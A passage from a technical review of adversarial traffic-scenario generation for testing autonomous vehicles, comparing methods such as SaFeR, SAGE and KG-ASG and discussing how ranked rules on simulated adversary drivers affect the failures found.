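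According to the paper, the margin of 50 ensures that every infeasible token has a higher loss than any feasible one. This is true only while the cars are less than about 50 metres apart. If a feasible token leaves them 60 metres apart, its loss is 60, so an infeasible token with V = 2, whose loss is 52, is chosen instead. At that distance a crash can usually be avoided, so the error would matter mostly when the network's estimate of V is wrong. Discarding the infeasible tokens whenever a feasible one exists would avoid the problem without a margin.

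The researchers tested the method on 1,000 scenarios from the Waymo data and 1,000 from nuPlan, another collection of recorded driving. The *collision rate* comes from runs in which the tested car repeated its recorded drive. The *solution rate* comes from runs in which a reactive planner drove the car, and is higher when the planner coped with more attacks. Speed divergence measures how far the adversary's speeds differ from those in the recordings. Besides *FREA*, the comparison includes ReGentS, which adjusts recorded paths by following gradients, SAFE-SIM, which uses a diffusion model, and ADV-BMT, which generates scenarios in reverse.

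| Method | Waymo: collision rate | Waymo: solution rate | Waymo: speed divergence | nuPlan: collision rate | nuPlan: solution rate | nuPlan: speed divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReGentS | 73.3% | 51.0% | 0.259 | 61.7% | 53.4% | 0.291 |
| *FREA* | 53.6% | 71.9% | 0.213 | 59.0% | 69.1% | 0.225 |
| SAFE-SIM | 61.6% | 54.9% | 0.197 | 74.9% | 61.5% | 0.201 |
| ADV-BMT | 91.5% | 32.4% | 0.251 | 87.7% | 31.0% | 0.287 |
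| *SaFeR* | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 75.7% | 80.1% | 0.179 |

*SaFeR* has the highest solution rate and the lowest speed divergence on both datasets. Its lead in acceleration divergence is much smaller (0.499 against 0.508 for SAFE-SIM on the Waymo data). Before any attack, its driving model scored 0.773 on Waymo's combined realism measure, slightly higher than the 0.764 scored by the best of four other models.

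The collision rate was measured against a car that repeats a recording and cannot brake, so it does not measure how often the attack would succeed against a working controller. When a planner drove instead, it solved 86.5% of the Waymo scenarios, so most of these tests found no fault in it. The remaining 13.5% may include planner faults, unavoidable crashes or both. The same planner had supplied a third of the data for the feasibility estimate, so a planner that had not might solve fewer scenarios.

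The researchers also tested the method on the Waymo data with parts removed or changed. "Ordinary attention" means the driving model lacks a component that filters out irrelevant traffic.

| Version | Collision rate | Solution rate | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 20 tokens | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 | 0.499 |
| No feasibility estimate | 82.7% | 52.7% | 0.187 | 0.501 |
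| Ordinary attention | 79.3% | 72.0% | 0.205 | 0.519 |
| 10 tokens | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 | 0.471 |
| 50 tokens | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 | 0.630 |
| 100 tokens | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 | 0.796 |

Without the feasibility estimate, the solution rate drops by 34 percentage points while realism hardly changes. A longer list of tokens has the opposite effect. Going from 20 tokens to 50 triples the speed divergence but lowers the solution rate by only five points. Avoidability and human-likeness are therefore largely separate in practice as well as in principle. (The paper's text mentions small gains in the solution rate beyond 20 tokens, but it is the collision rate that rises.)

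The method is very sensitive to the length of the list. With ten tokens, the adversary rarely causes a collision, but with 20 it causes a collision in three quarters of the scenarios. The researchers chose 20 using the same dataset they report results on, and a driving model with coarser or finer tokens would need a different number.

### Counting crashes by responsibility

Li, Ye and colleagues aim the attack at crashes for which the tested car would be responsible. Their optimiser alternates between the two cars. It plans a normal drive for the tested car that avoids collisions within that car's area of responsibility, which excludes cases such as being hit from behind. It then changes the adversary's path in the direction that most hinders this plan.

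They tested the attacks on a car that repeated its recorded drive and on one that held a constant speed.

| Tested car | Traffic | Collisions that were its fault | Other collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its recording | Recorded | 0.02% | 0.97% |
| Repeats its recording | Adversarial | 19.50% | 4.47% |
| Constant speed | Recorded | 8.00% | 10.35% |
| Constant speed | Adversarial | 17.25% | 6.34% |

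In both cases most of the added collisions were the tested car's fault. But neither car reacts to danger, so we can't tell much from the table about how a competent controller would do. For a third car, which adjusts its speed to the traffic, the share of collisions that were not its fault fell from 9.0% to 5.4%.

### Which restriction should rank highest

For regulatory testing, avoidability should come first. It would be unfair to refuse a car approval over a crash that no competent driver could have prevented. The standard also has to be public so that manufacturers can check and dispute a result, both of which are difficult with a learned value network. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already refers to a careful and competent human driver, and Xiao and colleagues use computer models of such a driver.

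Whether a collision counts as avoidable still depends on the choice of model. The three models would have avoided 88.7%, 79.7% and 97.1% of the same set of collisions. All three would have avoided 73.8%, and none would have avoided 2.2%. A regulator could fail a car only for crashes that every model avoids, and separately investigate those where the models' results differ. But the models only brake, so they are unreliable for crashes that a driver would avoid by steering.

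A regulator should rank human-likeness second, after avoidability, because approval is for driving on real roads, and lawfulness last, because cars must cope with people who break the law. If the regulator wants to estimate how many people will be hurt, human-likeness should come first, since unavoidable crashes count too.

Engineers debugging a controller also need avoidable crashes, but they can accept a looser standard, because a crash that only a perfect driver would have avoided may still point to a programming error. Ruan and colleagues aim for such borderline crashes. Human-likeness can rank last here, because a controller that ignores people on the pavement needs fixing even if the pedestrian who exposed the fault was walking strangely. Traffic rules are more useful, because engineers can relax them one at a time and see which violations the controller can handle.

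The evidence is mixed when the aim is to train the car. *FREA* reports collision rates in ordinary traffic for cars trained by each of three methods.

| Training traffic | Collision rate, Town 5 | Collision rate, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% | 39% |
| Unrestricted adversaries | 17% | 40% |
| Adversaries that leave a way out | 3% | 40% |

Avoidable attacks helped a great deal in one town but not in the other. Stoler and colleagues found that cars trained on their crash-based scenarios completed 40.4% of drives instead of 36.8% with CAT, and 42.8% instead of 39.8% with SEAL. Crash rates hardly changed, and most of the gain came from cars leaving the road less often. The attacks in their scenarios were also milder than those of the original generators, so the harshest attacks did not produce the best training results.

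Neither experiment compares human-likeness with avoidability, so ranking them for training has to rest on argument. Human-likeness should probably come first, because the car takes the habits it learns into ordinary traffic. A car trained against attackers that reverse into it might learn to keep far away from every parked car. Avoidability should be a close second, since an unavoidable crash gives the learning algorithm little information about which action was better.

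## What restrictions cost in the failures discovered

A rule takes away some of what an adversary could do and adds nothing in return. Let Φ be the set of traces that the current rules permit, and Φ′ the set that is left after the tester adds another rule. Every trace in Φ′ also belongs to Φ, so

worst severity in Φ′ ≤ worst severity in Φ.

The worst failure the adversary can cause therefore stays the same or becomes milder. The number of different failures it can cause, and the number of starting situations from which a failure is possible, also stay the same or fall. This holds if the adversary actually follows the rule and the tested car, the starting situations and the measure of severity do not change.

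### A braking example

The inequality does not show how many failures go undiscovered because of a rule, which depends on the situation. Suppose two cars travel at 25 m/s with 15 metres between them. The lead car brakes as hard as its rules allow. The follower keeps its speed for one second and then brakes at 8 m/s².

If the lead car may also brake at 8 m/s², it has slowed to 17 m/s by the time the follower reacts, and the gap has shrunk to 11 metres. From then on both cars slow at the same rate, so the follower hits the lead car at a relative speed of 8 m/s. With a limit of 7 m/s², the follower is closing at 7 m/s when it starts to brake. Because it brakes slightly harder than the lead car, the impact speed falls to about 5.1 m/s. With a limit of 6 m/s², the follower stops three metres short.

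In general, if the lead car brakes at a, the follower starts braking with a closing speed of a and a gap of 15 − a/2. As long as the lead car is still moving at the moment of impact, the impact speed v satisfies

v² = a² − 2(8 − a)(15 − a/2) = 38a − 240.

A small change to a rule can decide whether the test finds a failure. Lowering the limit from 8 to 7 reduces the impact speed by 2.9 m/s. Lowering it from 7 to 6.5 reduces the speed by almost as much again, and below about 6.4 there is no collision.

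The table adds a quicker and a slower follower. It gives the relative speed at impact in m/s.

| Lead car's braking limit | Follower reacts after 0.5 s | After 1 s | After 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | No collision | No collision | 6.9 |
| 7 m/s² | No collision | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 8 m/s² | No collision | 8.0 | 12.0 |

With the strictest limit, the test still catches the slowest follower but passes the one that reacts after one second. That follower is faulty because it drives with a gap of 15 metres, when it would need 25 to be safe behind a car with equally good brakes. If people brake at 7 or 8 m/s² in an emergency, the strictest limit makes the test miss a fault that could injure someone.

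### Why a learner may find more under rules

A rule can only shrink the set of failures an adversary could cause, but a learning adversary finds only some of that set, so a rule that makes the search easier can increase the number it finds. Suppose an unrestricted adversary could cause a failure in 90 of 100 scenes and learns to do so in 60% of them, or 54. If a rule reduces the 90 scenes to 80 but the adversary learns to cause a failure in 75% of those, it causes 60.

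A rule can make the search easier in several ways. It can forbid the one easy failure that the search would otherwise converge on, like the pedestrian who walks up to a stopped car. It leaves fewer actions to try. It can also rule out attacks that look promising but fail, such as a short cut across the verge that ends against a parked car.

Looser rules still allow every failure found under strict ones, so an adversary that does worse after the tester removes a rule has not been trained well enough. The tester should keep the failures from both runs.

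The argument also does not apply to averages, because a rule that mainly prevents low-speed collisions raises the mean impact speed of the remaining ones, even though the worst collision is no more severe.

### SAGE: an adjustable trade-off

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, measured how attack success changes as a tester gives more weight to attack and less to realism. Their program, SAGE, takes a recorded traffic scene and replaces one vehicle's path with a more dangerous one. A neural network trained on ordinary driving proposes 32 paths for that vehicle. The researchers then train it further on pairs of paths, preferring one path in each pair on two principles:

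- a feasible path, which stays within the road's edges and hits no bystander, always beats an infeasible one
- between two feasible paths, the one with the higher value of w × (adversarial reward) − (1 − w) × (realism penalty) wins, if the difference is large enough.

This ranking puts feasibility first, then trades off attack against realism through the weight w. Training makes the preferred path in each pair more likely but does not block the other, so the feasibility rule is not absolute. Nearly 90% of the network's paths satisfied it.

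The adversarial reward for a collision at time t in a scene of length T is 10(1 − t/T). Without a collision it is e^(−0.2d), where d is the smallest distance in metres between the centres of the two cars. A collision halfway through the scene earns 5 points and a near miss at 5 metres earns 0.37. The reward for a collision depends only on how early it happens, so it does not measure severity in the sense of impact speed. The realism penalty covers extreme acceleration, sharp turns and spinning on the spot, but it does not compare the path with human driving.

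To make the trade-off adjustable, the researchers train two copies of the network, one with w = 0.9 and one with w = 0.1, and then mix their parameters:

θ = λθ_attack + (1 − λ)θ_realism.

At λ = 0.5, every parameter is the average of its values in the two copies. The tester can change λ without retraining. The mixed network proposes a set of paths, and the program picks the best according to the tester's chosen weight.

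Averaging the two networks works because both copies started from the same network and stayed close to it. Averaging unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. Nie and colleagues prove that the mixture falls short of the best possible network by at most a constant times the squared distance between the copies. The proof assumes that the rewards are smooth and strongly concave in that region. This is a strong assumption for a neural network, but the rewards they measured between the two copies did follow a concave curve.

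### What SAGE gave up

The experiments used about 370 scenes from the Waymo data, the same scenes the researchers had used to train the two copies. The tested car first drove the original version of each scene. The program then chose an attack based on the path the car had taken, and the scene ran again with the attacker on a fixed path. The table shows the results for a car that repeated its recorded drive. Lower penalties are better.

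| Method | Attack success rate | Line-crossing penalty | Penalty for unnatural turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, least adversarial | 16.3% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| SAGE, halfway | 50.4% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, most adversarial | 76.2% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| GOOSE | 36.1% | 14.5 | 4.7 |
| SEAL | 63.9% | 11.6 | 3.0 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 9.1 | 8.9 |
| Scripted attacker | 100.0% | 7.7 | 2.8 |

As the weight on attack rises, SAGE's success rate more than quadruples while its line-crossing penalty barely changes. Its turns become less natural, which is the trade-off the tester allowed. CAT and the scripted attacker succeed more often than SAGE, but their line-crossing penalties are seven to nine times as high. GOOSE and SEAL have even higher penalties and succeed less often than SAGE at its most adversarial, so breaking more rules does not by itself produce more failures.

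The original tables label the scripted attacker "Rule", but it obeys no traffic rules. It takes points from the tested car's future path, mixes them with points from its own path and draws a smooth curve through them.

A car that repeats a recording cannot brake to avoid a collision. Nie and colleagues also attacked three drivers that can react: one trained by reinforcement learning, a standard car-following model, and a cautious rule-based driver that predicts collisions and slows down. The table gives attack success rates.

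| Tested car | SAGE, most adversarial | CAT | Scripted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its recording | 76.2% | 94.9% | 100.0% |
| Learned driver | 28.4% | 30.3% | 65.6% |
| Car-following model | 33.5% | 43.5% | 60.5% |
| Cautious driver | 19.8% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

CAT chooses from the paths of the same original network, so it is the closest comparison to SAGE. Its collision rate is 19 percentage points higher than SAGE's when the tested car replays a recording, 2 points higher against the learned driver, and no higher against the cautious driver. Most of the extra collisions disappeared once the tested car could react. The scripted attacker still causes many more collisions than SAGE against the learned driver, but its penalty for extreme acceleration and turning in that test is 114, compared with 2.5 for SAGE. Many of its extra collisions probably come from movements that no real car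 could make.

None of these differences is the price of a particular rule, because the methods also differ in what they reward and how they search.

### Removing one restriction from SAGE

The researchers came closer to such a price by changing one part of SAGE at a time and attacking the recorded drives again.

| Version | Attack success rate | Line-crossing penalty | Penalty for hitting other objects |
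|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.2% | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| No feasibility rule | 66.4% | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| Feasibility as a weighted penalty | 78.1% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| No realism penalty | 77.8% | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Removing the feasibility rule lowered the success rate by ten points, which could not happen with perfect search. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to take shortcuts off the road. It also hit other objects far more often, which may have stopped some attacks before they reached the tested car.

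The other two changes raised the success rate by about two points, or six to seven scenes, which could be due to chance. On this evidence, the realism penalty causes the search to miss at most a few failures, and the feasibility rule makes up for any failures it excludes.

### Training a car against the attacks

A tester who wants to improve the car as well as find its faults can judge a restriction by what the car learns from attacks that obey it. Nie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train cars against each kind of attack and tested them on 70 other scenes.

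| Training traffic | Collision rate, ordinary traffic | Route completed, ordinary traffic | Collision rate, SAGE attacks | Route completed, SAGE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 23% | 72% | 44% | 62% |
| SAGE | 16% | 77% | 31% | 69% |
| CAT | 18% | 67% | 37% | 58% |
| Scripted attacker | 13% | 63% | 33% | 50% |

The car trained against the scripted attacker had the fewest collisions in ordinary traffic, but it seems to have learned to drive timidly, since it drove about a third more slowly than the SAGE-trained car and completed less of its route. Each car also tended to do best against the attacks it had trained on. Under CAT's attacks, the CAT-trained car collided in 30% of drives and the SAGE-trained car in 31%. Under the scripted attacks, the car trained on them collided in 29% of drives and the SAGE-trained car in 33%.

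The SAGE-trained car completed more of its route than the other cars in every test, so the restrictions do not appear to have made training less useful. However, they may not fully explain the result, because SAGE's attacks also became gradually more aggressive during training. The researchers consider this part of their method's advantage over the more static attacks of CAT and the script.

### Removing restrictions in groups

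Nobody appears to have published an experiment that removes an adversary's ranked rules one at a time. Qin and colleagues, for instance, never ran their adversaries without rules. The closest test is in *KG-ASG*, which switched traffic rules and physical limits on and off separately. The percentages in the last three columns show how often the attacks broke each kind of restriction.

| Restrictions | Attack success rate | Penalty for hitting other objects | Excessive acceleration | Leaving the road | Signal violations |
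|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 1.72 | 58.8% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Traffic rules | 92.6% | 0.02 | 89.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Physical limits | 84.4% | 1.72 | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Both | 92.4% | 0.02 | 13.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Physical limits alone lowered attack success by twelve points, but adding the traffic rules reduced the drop to less than four. A filter that only discards paths from a fixed list could not have raised attack success in this way. As with SAGE, the penalty for hitting other objects is much lower when the traffic rules apply, so one possible explanation is that fewer attacks ended in a collision with something other than the target.

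The traffic rules also raised excessive acceleration from 59% to 90%, perhaps because the adversary replaced the forbidden manoeuvres with more violent lawful ones. A tester who adds a rule should therefore check whether the adversary has switched to behaviour the rules do not cover. Even with the physical limits in place, 13% of attacks exceeded the acceleration limit.

*CounterScene* (2026) similarly tests a single restriction, a penalty on jerky driving. Removing the penalty left the collision rate over three seconds at 4.0% and made the paths deviate about 7% more from the recorded ones. The penalty does not seem to have reduced the number of collisions found, but with so few collisions a small reduction would be hard to see.

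### How hard the cars hit

Attack success rates do not show whether a rule removes the worst crashes or the mildest. Finding out would require impact speeds with and without the rule, which none of these experiments provides. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) measures how widely impact speeds vary between scenarios, but not how a rule changes them.

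In *CCFM*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) report average impact speeds as they add restrictions. Their program produces collisions of a chosen type, such as rear-end or head-on, by imposing conditions on the adversary's path.

| Conditions | Collision rate | Average relative speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Point of contact | 51.6% | 2.3 m/s |
| Point of contact and angle | 48.4% | 2.6 m/s |
| Point of contact, angle and severity | 46.4% | 2.8 m/s |

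Each condition made collisions rarer and raised the average speed. This was intended for the severity condition but not for the angle condition.

The real increase in collision speed may be larger. Li and colleagues describe the speeds as averages over collisions, but they seem to have counted runs without a collision as zero. One rival method collided in only 4% of runs, and its average is 0.3 m/s with a standard deviation of 1.7 m/s, which fits mostly zeros and a few fast impacts. If so, the average speed per collision rose from about 4.5 to 6.0 m/s.

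They also limited the program to one target type of collision at a time. It then caused fewer collisions for every type, in between 28% and 40% of runs. But the average speed rose to 4.4 m/s when the target was cut-ins and fell to 2.2 m/s when it was rear-end collisions. The program often caused collisions of a type other than the target, and only 5% of those in the cut-in test were cut-ins. Whether a restriction raises or lowers severity thus depends on which behaviour it still allows.

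These conditions describe the crash the tester wants rather than lawful driving, so the results do not automatically apply to traffic rules. The results still show why a tester should report collision rate and impact speed separately.

### Adjustable confrontation intensity

Instead of removing rules, a tester can change how much the adversary cares about attacking. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, the adversary's reward is

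r = sin(α) × attack + cos(α) × own progress + penalties and collision reward.

The attack term rewards staying close to the tested car, slowing it down, braking hard near it and blocking its path. The angle α runs from 0 to 90 degrees, and the adversary observes it, so a single policy covers all intensities. The researchers tested five levels, from 9 to 81 degrees. At the lowest level, the attack term has a weight of 0.16 and the term for the adversary's own progress has a weight of 0.99. At the highest level, these weights are reversed. The reward function switches from penalising collisions to rewarding them at level 3.

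The tester starts at level 1 and raises the intensity until the tested car fails. The table gives collision rates for three controllers at a junction without traffic lights and for the rule-based controller on two other roads.

| Level | Junction: rule-based | Junction: learned | Junction: learned, with memory | Motorway: rule-based | Merging: rule-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
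| 2 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 28% | 44% | 32% | 20% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% | 98% | 12% | 18% |
| 5 | 98% | 96% | 98% | 80% | 16% |

At the junction, all three controllers nearly always crash at levels 4 and 5, so the results there show almost no difference between them. At level 5, the adversary nearly stops in the tested car's path. The lower levels are more informative. The controller with memory crashed in about a quarter of runs even when the adversary lost points for a collision, while the other two hardly ever did. The researchers nevertheless call it the most robust of the three, although the rule-based controller completed its task more often at each of the first three levels.

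In the motorway tests, the collision rate rose from 12% to 80% when intensity increased from level 4 to level 5. *Decision failures*, in which the tested car does not yield or reduce the danger when it should, fell from 40% to 34%. At least by this measure, the additional crashes did not come from additional mistakes by the tested car.

The figures should be read with some caution, because a separate experiment at the same junction, with the same kind of learned controller and the same level 3, produced a collision rate of 96% instead of 44%.

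*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that lets the tester choose a nominal, intermediate or challenging scene without using an adversary. The model learns from ordinary drives, about 500 dangerous situations from real driving records and many more simulated ones. The tested car came within three seconds of a collision in 28% of nominal scenes, 34% of intermediate scenes and 50% of challenging scenes. STRIVE, an adversarial method, produced such near misses in 30% of scenes. It also caused more than four times as many collisions as the new model in the same comparison, although the real situations that the model was meant to imitate contained none.

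Neither setting relaxes a rule. Engineers can use a result such as "fails at level 3" to compare controllers, but not to determine what another driver must do wrong before the car crashes.

### Road users who break the rules

The main objection to rule-bound adversaries is that real road users speed, run red lights and drift out of their lanes. Tests that use only lawful traffic may leave out the behaviour that causes many crashes.

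Data from real crashes support the objection. A rule against leaving the road would exclude many of the crashes in the videos used by Stoler and colleagues. When the researchers modelled their adversaries on these videos, more of the collisions were glancing blows and fewer were side-on or in line. This matches the real crashes, where drivers often manoeuvre in ways that soften the impact. Unrestricted attackers therefore do not reproduce real rule-breaking either.

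Crash videos cannot show how often an adversary should break a rule. They are not a random sample of crashes, and even a complete record would show only how common a violation is among crashes. To estimate risk, a tester also needs to know how common the violation is in all driving. If drivers were speeding in 30% of crashes and in 30% of all driving, speeding would be common in the record without making a crash more likely.

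Gong and colleagues object that real road users are not inherently adversarial. A driver who runs a red light usually does so without regard to who is coming, whereas a trained adversary would wait for the moment when the tested car cannot stop. Allowing an adversary to break a rule shows what could happen if someone broke that rule at the worst time, but it does not make the adversary realistic.

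Even careful drivers commit minor violations. The planner in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ranks its traffic rules and may temporarily break a lower-ranked rule to keep a higher-ranked one. An adversary that must keep every rule at all times is therefore held to a stricter standard than the self-driving car it tests.

### Relaxing the rules by level

The tester does not have to choose between a lawful adversary and a lawless one. With ranked rules, the test can start with all of them in force and relax them from the bottom:

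1. Train the adversary with every rule ranked above the failure goal, and record the failures.
2. Move the goal above the lowest rule, retrain, and record the new failures.
3. Repeat this one rule at a time, and stop before the adversary may ram the tested car.
4. Report each failure at the strictest level at which it occurred, with the rules that the adversary broke.

Moving the goal is better than deleting the rule, because the adversary will then break the rule only if it has to. If the levels are the braking limits from the earlier example, the report for the follower that reacts after one second would list no failure at 6 m/s² and increasingly hard impacts at 7 and 8 m/s². This shows an engineer how extreme the other driver has to be to cause a crash.

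The levels also provide a check on the training. If the adversary finds failures in fewer starting situations at one level than at the level before, it has missed failures that are known to exist.

Ten strictly ranked rules can be in force in 1,024 combinations, but relaxing them one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked, takes at most 11 training runs. Relaxing them in groups takes fewer. The right order can also depend on who is driving. *ScenicRules*, by Chang and colleagues, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may put progress above road compliance and drive against the traffic. An adversary that plays an ambulance would therefore need its own order of relaxation.

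However, a rule's importance may not match how often drivers break it. If the speed limit ranks above lane keeping, the test allows drifting out of the lane before speeding, although many drivers speed every day. A tester who cares most about common behaviour should relax the most frequently broken rules first, and needs observations of ordinary traffic to identify them. If the ranking does not order two rules, the tester can try both orders or relax them together.

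Relaxing rules by level answers the objection better than any fixed set of rules could, provided the tester gives failures at different levels different weight. A failure against lawful traffic is a strong reason to change the controller. A failure that requires another driver to speed matters more the more often drivers speed, and more if a careful driver would have avoided it. The nearest precedent is *SaFeR*, where lengthening the lists of permitted actions changed how human-like the driving was, not which rules the adversary obeyed.

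The tester also has to decide how far to loosen the limits. One sensible stopping point is the level at which a model of a careful driver crashes about as often as the tested car, because failures beyond that level no longer distinguish a good controller from a bad one. In the braking example, the follower that reacts after half a second avoids a collision even at the loosest limit, so all three levels are worth testing.
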